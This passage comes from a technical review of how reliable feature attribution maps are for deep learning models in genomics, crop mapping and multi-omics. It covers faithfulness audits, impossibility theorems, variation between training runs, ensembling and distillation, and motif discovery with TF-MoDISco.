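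The poor recovery of SP1 and TBP sites is also ambiguous. Han and Kim's TBP models gave random DNA a higher average score than real binding sites. If the audited models rely on letter composition in the same way, a faithful map should spread its scores across the sequence, and a map that picked out the binding site would misrepresent the model. Zhou and colleagues suspect that letter composition distorts the explanations, but it may instead have affected what the models learned.

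Several choices make the comparison between methods less informative. Taking absolute values of the scores removed the distinction between evidence for and against binding. The Jacobian measures links between pairs of positions, and averaging them into one score per base loses most of that pairwise information. DNABERT-2 classified only 58.7 per cent of the MAX sequences correctly, so its maps for that protein describe a model that has learned little. The annotated sequences include training data, and 84 per cent of them are for CTCF or MAX, so the large total is weaker evidence about the three harder proteins. Zhou and colleagues do not describe a random ranking in their own audit, although they recommend one.

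### How researchers check their maps

Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 papers on genomics and related fields, published from 2010 to 2025, to find out how common such checks are. They found that 86 per cent used a single attribution or other interpretability method, and nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the results made sense. Most showed one to three successful examples without saying how many others the researchers had examined. Only 2.81 per cent, or about 100 papers, tested an interpretation in the laboratory.

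A language model extracted these figures from the papers. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model 98 per cent of the time overall and 96 per cent of the time on the type of validation. That is accurate enough to trust a figure like 86 per cent, but the check is weaker evidence for the figure on laboratory tests, because a random sample of 100 papers would contain only about three that reported them. The search matched abstracts with broad terms such as "protein" and "feature importance", so it covers much more than large DNA models.

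Machine-learning researchers test faithfulness more often. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to survey 617 papers from three leading conferences and found that 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness. In their separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44 per cent said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge.

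### Which findings survive the obvious reply

Attribution methods often disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model has ten inputs: the gene's two redundant switches and eight inputs that do nothing. Shapley values rank the two switches first, which gives a deletion area of 0.18. The gradient correctly gives all ten inputs a sensitivity of zero, so their order is arbitrary and the expected area is 0.67, the same as for a random ranking. The gradient does worse here because the deletion test measures contributions, not sensitivities.

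The low correlations in the audit therefore do not prove that any method is wrong. The near-zero correlation between Integrated Gradients and the Jacobian is the least surprising, because Integrated Gradients divides up the output, while the Jacobian measures links between positions. Disagreement between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients is more informative, since both estimate contributions, but their top 20 bases mostly matched.

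Despite the reply, the failure to recover SP1 and TBP sites matters in practice, because a biologist could not have used any of the five methods to find those sites, whatever each one measures. The survey and the finding about selected examples also still matter, because a researcher who uses only one method and checks it by eye can't tell whether it is wrong or measures something different.

The reply also requires researchers to state their question beforehand. Otherwise, they can excuse any failed test as a test of something else. Moshkovitz and colleagues found formal definitions of what an explanation should achieve in only 11 per cent of the papers they surveyed.

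### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some methods cannot reliably answer certain questions. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the output at the reference, or minus the average output over several references. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

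The problem arises even with one input. Suppose a model predicts a gene's activity from the concentration x of a protein. The actual concentration is 1, the reference is 0, and a biologist wants to know whether adding a little more protein would raise the activity.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
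| C: the larger of x and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With a single input, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Models A and B therefore get the same score, even though more protein raises the activity in A and lowers it in B. Models A and C behave identically near 1 but get different scores because they differ at the reference. By linearity, the same problem arises in larger models, since any of these functions could be one term in a sum over thousands of inputs.

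The general theorem concerns any rule that uses only the score to choose between two descriptions of the model near x, such as "rising" and "falling". Let p be the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the model is rising, and q its worst-case chance when the model is falling. Then

p + q ≤ 1,

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof requires that the reference lies outside the neighbourhood in question and that the model could take a wide range of shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

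This worst-case result doesn't mean that scores are useless for most trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values did little better than chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

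The theorem assumes continuous inputs, so it does not apply directly to a DNA base, which has only four possible values. The redundant switches still show the same weakness, because each has a Shapley value of 0.5 even though breaking either one alone changes nothing.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether a fairly smooth model is sensitive to a group of ten inputs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent. At 0.1 seconds per run, that takes 33 minutes. For a single DNA base, a mutation scan gives the exact answer in three extra runs. The theorems are therefore a reason to choose a method that suits the question. They don't undermine the use of contributions to divide up a prediction.

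### From the model to nature

Oh and Jin argue that even if a map passes every test and the model predicts new data accurately, these results don't justify a claim about how nature works. Checking the model's reliability means comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and checking faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the causes and mechanisms of the phenomenon, so better results on both cannot show that the model works as nature does.

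In networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays, saliency maps highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps were faithful to the networks. The markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half of their performance at new hospitals.

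Testing at more hospitals exposes that kind of shortcut, but not one that holds at every hospital. If patients with the disease always lay differently on the table, a model that relied on posture would make the same predictions as one that relied on the lungs, and no amount of ordinary data could distinguish the two models. A researcher would have to alter the images or find a ward where everyone lies the same way. Both require knowledge about the disease or the patients that the researcher can't get from the model.

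A model that is right about every possible input may still reach its answers through a different process from the one in nature. Two such models could have different internal workings and equally faithful explanations, and the test results would not show which one resembles nature. Building known causes into the model helps, but then the researcher has supplied the structure instead of discovering it. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that theory or other evidence gives some reason to take them seriously.

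Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, are more optimistic. They distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world, and allow the second under stated conditions. Their starting point is that training pushes a model towards a known ideal. A model trained to minimise squared error, for example, approximates the average outcome Y for each input X. The researcher then follows five steps:

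1. State the scientific question in mathematical form.
2. Show that the ideal model would answer it, perhaps with some extra knowledge about how the inputs vary together.
3. Choose a calculation that turns the ideal model into the answer, and gives nearly the right answer for a model that is nearly ideal.
4. Estimate the answer from the real model, using realistic data.
5. Calculate the uncertainty from both the model and the limited data.

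Their example uses Portuguese school records to estimate the mathematics grade expected of a pupil with a given grade in Portuguese. A neural network predicts the mathematics grade from all the recorded attributes, and its predictions are averaged over realistic pupils with each Portuguese grade. Retraining the network and resampling the data give error bars, which are narrow for grades from 8 to 17 and wide outside that range, where there are few pupils. The error bars assume that the training procedure is right on average, which nobody can test.

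These conditions exclude many published attribution maps, including those made with marginal Shapley values or single-base masks, which use unrealistic inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues also regard images as an open problem, because scientists ask about objects and the model takes in pixels. Their theory covers supervised learning from independent samples. Evo 2 has an ideal prediction to learn, the true probability of the next base, but it trains on related genomes, which are not independent samples.

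The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Freiesleben and colleagues claim only that a model can reveal associations, such as pupils with good Portuguese grades tending to do well in mathematics, and they say that these are not generally causal. Oh and Jin argue only that reliability and faithfulness do not justify claims about causes and mechanisms. A biologist who accepts both positions can conclude from a well-tested model that a motif is associated with gene activity in the data, but not that the motif causes it.

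Despite Oh and Jin's argument, a faithful map can still be evidence about causes. If accurate models rely on a motif more often when cells use it than when they don't, then finding that a model relies on the motif makes it more likely that cells use it. This condition is itself a claim about nature, but biologists can test it on motifs whose effects they already know. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a similar case by comparing explanations to the simplified models that scientists use productively once they know where the simplifications fail.

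Laboratory experiments can measure how far to trust such a map if researchers choose the test sites well. Zhou and colleagues recommend sampling sites at random from the whole range of scores, including known functional sites that scored low, and registering the choices before the experiment. Testing only the highest-scoring sites would show how often a high score is right but not how many important sites the map missed.

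## Comparing checkpoints and training runs

A faithful attribution map describes one checkpoint. Training the same network again usually gives another checkpoint that predicts about equally well, and its map can look different even when both maps are faithful. Finding out what a kind of model relies on, or how that changes during training, requires comparing several checkpoints and separating real differences between them from noise in the attribution method.

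### Why equally accurate models give different scores

A model's accuracy depends on its outputs for real inputs, which leaves its gradients largely unconstrained. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves this for a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a function h. For almost any continuous and bounded function g, even one unrelated to h, there is a third function that puts every input in the same class as h but has the gradient of g everywhere except close to the boundary between the classes.

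The construction is simple. Let h(x) = x and g(x) = sin x, and away from zero define

ĥ(x) = sin x + 2 for x > 0, and ĥ(x) = sin x − 2 for x < 0.

Because sin x stays between −1 and 1, ĥ always has the same sign as h. But at x = π the slope of h is 1 and the slope of ĥ is −1, so a small increase in x supports the class under h and counts against it under ĥ.

The theorem fixes only the class, not the probability, and training on probabilities would rule out many such functions. Evidence from trained networks is therefore more useful. Black and colleagues trained 500 small networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the random seed, and compared the gradients of pairs of networks at the same test points. On a small set of German credit records, two networks shared on average 27 per cent of their top five features for the same person. A single network's top five features for two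 different people overlapped by 20 per cent, so the networks barely agreed on anything specific to the person. On a larger census dataset, the figures were 83 and 46 per cent.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models, called a Rashomon set. This set contains all the models whose error is within some tolerance of the best.

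In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 small networks that differed in only one source of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. On tabular data, varying the initial weights generally gave the lowest overlap between the networks' top features. It also spread the accuracies more widely, which left fewer networks in the Rashomon set, the group whose accuracy is close to that of the best network. The top features can therefore overlap less in a small Rashomon set than in a large one. On images, the three sources differed less.

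Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same pretrained weights, so only the new output layer has random initial weights. The runs' attribution maps may agree closely because of this shared start, so their agreement is weak evidence that repeating the pretraining would produce the same map.

### Making two maps comparable

In a fair comparison, only the weights differ. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026), which follows text classifiers through fine-tuning, uses the same held-out inputs after every epoch, so the inputs cannot cause changes in the maps. The target output, the reference and the attribution method's settings should also stay the same.

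Even a fixed reference can produce different outputs at two checkpoints. Suppose both checkpoints give an input a logit of 5, but the first gives the masked reference a logit of 0 and the second gives it 3. The contributions then add up to 5 in the first map and 2 in the second. Recording the reference output, f(x′), for every checkpoint shows this difference. For one-hot DNA, it is also best to subtract the mean gradient at each position before comparing maps.

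Logits often grow as a classifier becomes more confident, which enlarges all the scores without changing their pattern. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* corrects for this by dividing each score's absolute value by the total:

ãᵢ = |aᵢ| / (Σⱼ|aⱼ| + ε),

where ε again prevents division by zero. This makes the maps (3, −1) and (−3, 1) identical, although they are opposites. Dividing the signed scores by the same total avoids the problem. Either version hides the total itself, so a checkpoint that has learned almost nothing can have as vivid a map as a fully trained one. Researchers should report the total alongside the normalised map.

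A base model and its fine-tuned version may share no output. If both can still predict hidden letters, the likelihood of the sequence is a suitable target for attribution. Otherwise, a researcher can train the same kind of probe on each model and explain the probe's logit. The two probes will also differ, so training each one several times shows how much of the change in the attribution maps comes from the probes alone.

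### Correlation, overlap and the noise floor

Three measures cover most needs. Besides Spearman's rank correlation, researchers can use the signed (Pearson) correlation, which compares the sizes and directions of the scores. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring inputs that two maps have in common:

S_k = |top k of map 1 ∩ top k of map 2| / k.

The table compares the map (8, 4, 2, −1) with three others, choosing the top two inputs by absolute value.

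| Second map | Signed correlation | Rank correlation | Top-two overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 8, 4, −2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−8, −4, −2, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (8, 2, 4, −1) | 0.91 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the two models agree on which inputs matter but disagree completely about what those inputs are evidence for. Overlap should also be compared with the level expected by chance, k/n for the top k of n inputs. For example, two random top fives from ten bands share half their bands on average, and about one pair in ten shares at least four.

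Some of the disagreement between two models comes from the attribution method. Shapley sampling, for example, gives a slightly different map each time. A researcher can measure this noise floor by running the method twice on the same checkpoint with different random seeds. If the repeats correlate at r₁₁ for the first model and r₂₂ for the second, and the two models' maps correlate at r₁₂, an estimate of the correlation without sampling noise is

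r₁₂ / √(r₁₁r₂₂).

If repeat maps from the same model correlate at 0.8 and maps from the two models correlate at 0.72, the corrected correlation between models is 0.9, so most of the apparent difference was noise. The correction assumes independent errors and becomes unreliable when the repeats agree poorly. A plain gradient or mutation scan gives the same map every time apart from rounding, but a map averaged over inputs still depends on which inputs were used, and resampling them measures how much it varies.

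### Two runs of a crop-mapping model

Tahiliani and colleagues found that a small difference between two rankings could reverse a practical conclusion. They used PASTIS, a set of 2,433 Sentinel-2 image series from four regions of France. Each series has ten spectral bands and 38 to 61 dates. Their network, U-TAE, combines convolutions with attention over the dates and assigns a crop to every pixel. They trained it twice with the same code, settings and random seed, but the runs diverged because some GPU operations are not exactly repeatable.

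The runs were almost equally accurate on the seven crops, with a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 0.9131 for Run A and 0.9137 for Run B. For each crop, intersection over union is the area that both the prediction and the true map assign to the crop, divided by the area that either assigns to it. The researchers then ranked the bands by their average Shapley value.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
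|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | B04 | B07 | B11 | B08 | B12 | B05 |
| Run B | B07 | B11 | B08 | B04 | B05 | B12 |

The rank correlation was 0.92, and both rankings did well on the frozen networks. Run A's ranking had a deletion area of 0.076, compared with 0.259 for random orders, and Run B's had 0.074, compared with 0.245. Run B's advantage shrank but did not disappear when the researchers replaced bands with their averages or with values from other patches instead of zeros.

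They then trained new networks on five bands at a time, with five seeds for each set. The table gives the average mIoU.

| Bands | Run A's ranking | Run B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.889 | 0.905 |
| Bottom five | 0.905 | 0.898 |

Both differences are statistically significant. For comparison, all ten bands gave 0.911 and one random set of five gave 0.902. A sensor designer would have chosen the worse half of the bands by following Run A's ranking and the better half by following Run B's.

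The two top fives share four bands, so the reversal comes entirely from B12, a short-wave infrared band, and B05, a red-edge band. Across random five-band sets, including either band made little difference to the average mIoU, changing it by 0.003 for B05 and less than 0.001 for B12. Run A's top five was the worst of 23 sets that the researchers compared at one seed. It looks like an unlucky combination. The evidence against attribution would be stronger if high-scoring bands generally did badly.

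When the researchers resampled the test patches, B12 consistently scored higher than B05 in Run A and lower in Run B, so the swap was not due to noise in the estimates. Rankings also varied in two further networks with different seeds, and only B04, B07 and B08 were in the top five of all four networks.

With all 18 crops and bands ranked using a network trained on them, the top five bands beat the bottom five by 0.005 and a random five by 0.006, but neither difference was significant. Each set of five scored 0.026 to 0.032 lower than all ten bands. The reversal therefore did not recur on this harder task, but choosing bands by rank brought no clear benefit either.

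The averaging method also affected the band rankings. For Run B, averaging signed Shapley values over the crops put B07 first, while averaging absolute values put B08 first. For Run A, switching to absolute values swapped B06 and B08, moving one into the top five and the other out. The new top five then did better than the new bottom five by 0.006, although with only three seeds this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

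Redundancy between bands is a plausible explanation. Tahiliani and colleagues measured it with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σᵢλᵢ)² / Σᵢλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the bands' correlation matrix. Five unrelated bands give 5, and five copies of one band give 1. For two bands with correlation r, the formula reduces to 2/(1 + r²), so a correlation of 0.9 leaves the equivalent of only 1.1 independent bands. Over all 252 possible sets of five bands, the ratio lay between 1.35 and 2.62.

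This helps explain why many sets work about equally well, but it does not identify the best one. None of the redundancy measures in the study predicted U-TAE's accuracy across the 23 sets. A simpler classifier that processed one pixel at a time performed better with Run A's top five, so which bands are useful also depends on the model.

The study covers one network design, trained for one task on French farmland, and most of its tests use seven of the easier crops. A ranking from a ten-band network may not apply to a five-band one, which may combine the remaining bands differently. Fine-tuned foundation models could be either more stable or less stable.

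### Choosing bands by attribution

Haidar and Oramas (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Explainability-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Hyperspectral Imaging*. They trained two small convolutional networks on two hyperspectral scenes, Pavia University (103 bands) and Salinas (204 bands). They ranked the bands using LRP, SHAP and RISE, kept the 30 whose removal or restoration changed the networks' confidence most, and retrained each network five times. The table gives the percentage of test pixels classified correctly.

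| Network and scene | All bands | 30 bands, range over the three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tri-CNN, Pavia | 91.9 | 91.2–91.7 |
| Tri-CNN, Salinas | 99.9 | 99.8–99.9 |
| HSI-CNN, Pavia | 95.3 | 92.9–93.0 |
| HSI-CNN, Salinas | 97.3 | 94.8–95.9 |

Tri-CNN lost almost nothing, while HSI-CNN lost 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. An engineer who needs a smaller input can use this result. But it does not show that attribution found the right bands, because Haidar and Oramas did not retrain on 30 random bands or on the 30 lowest-ranked ones. Those controls exposed the problem in the crop-mapping study. Pavia's bands are about 4 nm apart, so 30 evenly spaced ones would still sample the spectrum every 14 nm and might do just as well.

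The study's own results suggest the same. On Pavia with Tri-CNN, the selected bands clustered around 550 nm for LRP and around 700 to 730 nm for the other two methods, yet accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point, as one would expect if neighbouring wavelengths carry much the same information. Both studies found that a model can do well with far fewer bands, but neither shows that an attribution ranking is needed to choose them.

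### Rankings of molecules across runs

Unstable rankings are a greater problem when the ranking is the scientific result. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that process each kind of molecule in its own small network, then combine the results in a final network. The researchers ranked molecules by their average absolute SHAP score. The data came from human lung cells, with and without influenza infection. One dataset measured 4,896 proteins, 491 lipids and 138 metabolites in only 60 samples.

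Ten networks were trained for each setting. Some molecules that ranked among the most important in one run fell below the median in another that differed only in its random initial weights and dropout. Others usually ranked near the bottom but occasionally reached the top, so a biologist who looked at only one run could have picked them as leading candidates.

The researchers also added up to 4,000 columns of random numbers to the metabolite data. They compared rankings using a weighted version of Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of features keep their order and gives more weight to pairs near the top. Agreement with the original ranking fell steadily as they added noise. Adjusting the layer sizes to match the inputs did not consistently make rankings more stable. It helped when the protein network started with 128 units per layer, but test performance fell. When the network started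 with 512, rankings were more stable if the sizes stayed fixed.

With thousands of features and 60 samples, many combinations of features can separate infected from healthy cells, so this much instability is unsurprising. A large pretrained model might be more stable. But fine-tuning datasets in biology are often just as small, so Claborne and colleagues' advice to plot each molecule's rank over several runs, instead of reporting its rank in one, is relevant there too.

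### Following a model through training

Checkpoints from the same run are easier to obtain than repeated runs because training software saves them anyway. But consecutive checkpoints share nearly all their training history, so close agreement between their attribution maps shows that the map has stabilized in that run. It doesn't show that another run would produce the same map.

In *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) tracked attribution maps through training in four small models, with three random seeds each. The models predict whether a T-cell receptor, a protein on an immune cell, will bind a fragment of a virus or other target. Each receptor has an alpha and a beta chain, and a molecule called MHC presents the fragment to it. The researchers measured how often high-scoring amino acids lay where each chain touches the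 fragment.

In a transformer called TULIP, the results for the two chains rose and fell largely together over training when the model received the MHC type (a correlation of 0.68), but not when it did not receive it (0.06). The researchers suggest that without the MHC type, the model uses one chain as a substitute for it and learns about the other chain separately. The comparison is fair because both versions have the same design and attribution method. But two measures that improve with training will also correlate, so the 0.68 may partly reflect general progress.

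Their claim that convolutional networks rely more on the fragment and transformers more on the receptor has less support. They studied only one convolutional network, and used Grad-CAM for it but other methods for the transformers, so the difference could come from the attribution methods.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports a larger-scale test, though on a language model. It follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3-7B-Think through supervised fine-tuning and two later stages of training. Scores for the parts of the prompt shifted most during supervised fine-tuning and less during the final reinforcement learning. The test used cases that the model got wrong at an early checkpoint, so some later improvement would be likely even by chance. A random set of prompts would better show how the model changed overall.

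There are few direct tests on large scientific models. One compares early and late checkpoints of the GraphDOP weather model, though that model is fairly small. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compare early and late epochs of the single-cell model scGPT+STATE, as described below. Neither test compares independent pretraining runs, and no one seems to have published such a comparison for a model the size of Evo 2. Developers usually release only one set of final weights, so it is unknown how much attribution maps would vary between runs.

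### Averaging over runs

Averaging the maps from several runs keeps the patterns the runs share and reduces those specific to each run. For plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, the average of the signed maps is exactly the map of a model that averages the runs' outputs, provided all the maps use the same reference. An average of absolute scores has no such interpretation.

If single-run maps correlate at ρ and their differences are independent, the averages of two separate groups of M runs should correlate at

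R = Mρ / [1 + (M − 1)ρ].

| Correlation between single runs | Averages of 5 runs | Averages of 10 runs | Runs needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 3 |

Black and colleagues tested averaging in 2021 with groups of 5 to 20 networks and reported that it doubled the agreement between maps on average. They describe agreement as improving linearly with the number of networks, whereas the formula predicts that the gains will level off, so the table is only a guide. They also had the group decline to classify an input when the networks' votes were too close. This made the remaining maps even more consistent, especially where many inputs had close votes.

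Attribution maps averaged across training runs can also fail to match any individual run. If half the runs rely on red-edge light and half on near-infrared, the average map gives each band half the credit, although no run uses both. The separate maps are worth keeping because they show such a split.

### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Explaining ten models takes ten times the computation of explaining one. Distillation avoids this by training a single student model to reproduce the predictions of several teacher models. Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues describe a version called DEGU in *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*. They trained ten teachers of the same design from different initial weights, then trained a student to predict both the average of the teachers' outputs and how much those outputs varied. Running the student takes 90 per cent less computation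 than running all ten teachers.

The researchers tested DEGU on small networks that predict the activity of regulatory DNA in fly and human cells, and compared ten students with ten ordinary networks. For 1,000 highly active fly or human sequences, the students' attribution maps were closer to the teachers' average map than the ordinary networks' maps were, and varied less from one network to another. This held across several datasets and for two attribution methods, and the students still agreed better after the researchers normalised the scores. The students' predictive accuracy stopped improving at about five teachers, while the ensemble's kept improving up to about ten.

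The students are more consistent partly because they learn from the same teachers and so share the teachers' mistakes. A stricter test would distil separate groups of teachers and compare the resulting students. The researchers also assume that the teachers' average map best reflects the biology. Their tests on laboratory measurements of single-letter variants provide better evidence. In these tests, the students' predictions generally correlated more strongly with the measured effects than those of ordinary networks did.

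Distillation can also constrain a model on sequences that nobody has measured, including mutants, because the teachers can label any sequence. When Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues trained students on randomly mutated sequences with the teachers' labels, the students matched the teachers more closely on altered DNA. Attribution depends on how a model behaves on sequences close to the original. *Distilling the Knowledge of Ensembles for Uncertainty-Aware Genomic Deep Learning* (2026), a methods chapter by the same group, introduces the approach to other researchers.

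Developers of larger models also use distillation, mainly to improve predictions. According to *Dark DNA Unveiled*, the first AlphaGenome went through a distillation stage after 64 models were trained. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* tests how ensembling and distillation affect the model's performance. For proteins, *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* reports that training ESM models on one another's most confident predictions gave state-of-the-art predictions of variant effects. Better predictions do not guarantee more consistent maps, so the main evidence that distillation makes maps more consistent still comes from DEGU's small networks.

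### How many runs to explain

The number of training runs needed depends on the claim and on how much the attribution maps vary between runs. A researcher can measure that variation in a small pilot before training more models.

1. **Decide what the claim covers.** A claim about one released checkpoint needs only that checkpoint. A claim about what a training recipe learns, or about the data, needs several runs.
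2. **Measure the noise floor.** Explain a few hundred inputs twice with one checkpoint. If the two maps disagree, take more samples before training anything.
3. **Explain three runs of similar accuracy.** Use the same inputs, target and reference. Two runs give only one comparison, which may be unusually good or bad.
4. **Find the source of the disagreement.** If the correlation between runs is low but rises to nearly 1 after the correction for noise, more samples per run will help most. If it stays low, the models really differ.
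5. **Choose the number of runs.** For an average map, put the uncorrected correlation into the formula for R. For a list of top features, count how often each one makes the list.
6. **Check the decision that depends on the scores.** Before choosing bands, for example, compare rankings from at least two runs and two ways of averaging, then retrain on a few sets, including random ones.

Many runs are needed to establish a short list of bands. If a band makes the top five in all M independent runs, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it does so in at least a share 0.05^(1/M) of all runs. This share is 37 per cent for three runs, 55 per cent for five and 74 per cent for ten. To show with the same confidence that a band makes the list at least 95 per cent of the time, we need 59 runs, and the band must make the list in all of them. In the crop-mapping study, even the three bands that made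 all four lists could be missing from about half of future lists.

When a model is too large to pretrain again, researchers can still repeat the fine-tuning or the probe, and compare other released models of the same family. Those comparisons measure only part of the variation, so claims about what models learn in pretraining should be limited to the checkpoints examined.

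## Combining scores over datasets

To learn what a model relies on across a region, a genome or a group of patients, scientists must choose which inputs to score and how to summarise the scores. Either choice can change the conclusion even when the checkpoint stays the same.

### Signed means and mean magnitudes

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of forest and lake images, and a near-infrared band contributes +1 to the "forest" logit in every forest image and −1 in every lake image. The band's signed mean is 0 and its mean magnitude is 1. Both are correct, because the band leaves the average logit unchanged but moves every image's logit by 1. Ranking bands by signed mean would put this one last, although it separates the two classes perfectly.

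The signed mean also changes with the mix of classes. If the score is +1 for forest images and −1 for the others, and a share p of the images show forest, the signed mean is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, or 0.6 when 80 per cent are forest. Averaging within each class first gives +1 and −1 whatever the mix.

Mean magnitudes have a different weakness, which is that noise doesn't cancel out. If a band has no effect but sampling error gives its Shapley estimates a standard deviation of 0.5 around zero, its mean magnitude will be about 0.4 however many images the researcher adds, and it would outrank a band that reliably contributes 0.3. In the crop-mapping study, switching between signed and absolute averages changed which bands made the top five.

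The order of adding scores and taking magnitudes also affects the result. If a band's two pixels in an image score 3 and −2, adding them first gives the band a magnitude of 1 for that image, while taking magnitudes first gives 5. Taking magnitudes first favours bands with noisy textures.

Some researchers rescale each input's scores before combining them. *BaGGLS* (2025), which describes a statistical method for finding interactions between motifs, takes the absolute average of the scores at each motif match and scales the results to add up to 1 within each sequence. This stops a few strong predictions from dominating, but motif scores of 8 and 2 end up the same as scores of 0.08 and 0.02.

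A mean may also be far from the scores of nearly all inputs. When Han and Kim measured the recovery of known CTCF binding sites, the average was 0.59, but most sequences scored close to 0 or 1. The average therefore reflects how often the method found the site, which a histogram would have shown.

### How TF-MoDISco builds motifs

Averaging by position works for spectral bands because a band means the same thing in every image. It fails for DNA because a motif can lie anywhere in a sequence and on either strand. TF-MoDISco gets round this by finding the high-scoring stretches and aligning them before it averages. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe the steps:

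1. Add up the scores in a sliding window and compare the totals with those from shuffled sequences or a fitted noise curve. Keep the windows that pass a threshold, which depends on the false discovery rate (the expected share of kept windows that are noise). Widen each window slightly to get a "seqlet".
2. Separate the seqlets by whether they raise or lower the output. If the model has several outputs, also separate them by which outputs they affect.
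3. Compare pairs of seqlets at different alignments and on both strands.
4. Treat similar seqlets as linked and find densely linked groups.
5. Align the seqlets in each group and average their scores at each position to get a motif. Then trim the edges, repeat the clustering, split groups that mix two patterns and merge near-duplicates.

For the comparison, the program uses the scores of the letters present and estimates of what the other three letters would score. With Input×Gradient, the gradients themselves supply these estimates. The similarity of two lists of scores a and b is

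J(a, b) = Σᵢ sign(aᵢbᵢ) min(|aᵢ|, |bᵢ|) / Σᵢ max(|aᵢ|, |bᵢ|).

Shrikumar and colleagues chose this measure because a single large score can dominate a correlation. They compare (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) with two other lists. The first matches only the 4 and has zeros elsewhere, and the second matches everything except the 4. The correlation is 0.98 for the first list and 0.87 for the second, even though the first agrees at only one position and the second at six. J is higher for the second list, at 7/11 compared with 4/11 for the first.

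By default, if fewer than 3 per cent of windows pass the threshold, the program lowers it until 3 per cent do. It can therefore extract seqlets from a model that has learned nothing. Later steps remove some of the noise, but running the whole procedure on shuffled sequences is still a worthwhile control.

### Motifs from 945 models

Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, applied TF-MoDISco to 189 types of fetal cell. For each type, they trained five models to predict DNA accessibility using ChromBPNet, the small convolutional network mentioned earlier, then scored the bases with DeepLIFT and ran TF-MoDISco. They merged the results into 508 motifs, 38 of which resembled nothing in the databases of known motifs.

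Only 15 of the 508 motifs, or 3 per cent, lowered predicted accessibility, but in several organs they accounted for more than a third of the places where a motif affected the prediction. Counting motifs rather than their occurrences would therefore make negative effects in those organs look rarer than they are.

Liu and colleagues also found both positive and negative forms of the motifs for the proteins NFY and YY1/2, so a signed average over all NFY sites would hide part of the effect. *Multiple instance fine-mapping* describes a similar case, in which patterns with opposite effects both matched the motif of the protein ARID3A. To investigate, the researchers copied the negative patterns' characteristic letters into sequences with the positive patterns, and vice versa, and reran the model.

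The negative motifs passed two checks. Liu and colleagues first tested the models by disrupting 1,000 occurrences of each motif. Predicted accessibility fell for positive motifs and rose slightly for negative ones. They then looked for evidence about cells in genetic variants that affect gene expression in people. Variants in positive motifs tended to lower expression and those in negative motifs tended to raise it, though only a small fraction of the variants fell in any motif.

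More than half of the 508 motifs were composites of two binding sites. A composite shows only that the two sites often occur side by side with high scores, not that the two proteins work together. To test for joint effects, Liu and colleagues inserted the pairs into other sequences at various spacings. They found a significant effect beyond the sum of the separate ones for 67 of the 138 composites they tested.

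### What motif summaries miss

TF-MoDISco breaks up groups of fewer than 30 seqlets by default, so it can miss rare motifs. Filtering its output may remove more motifs. *Integrating multi-omic QTLs and predictive models reveals regulatory architectures* reports discarding patterns with fewer than 40 to 50 seqlets, as well as those with more than 50 per cent G and C. The second rule removes some artefacts, but it would also remove real motifs such as NRF1's, which is rich in G and C and common in promoters.

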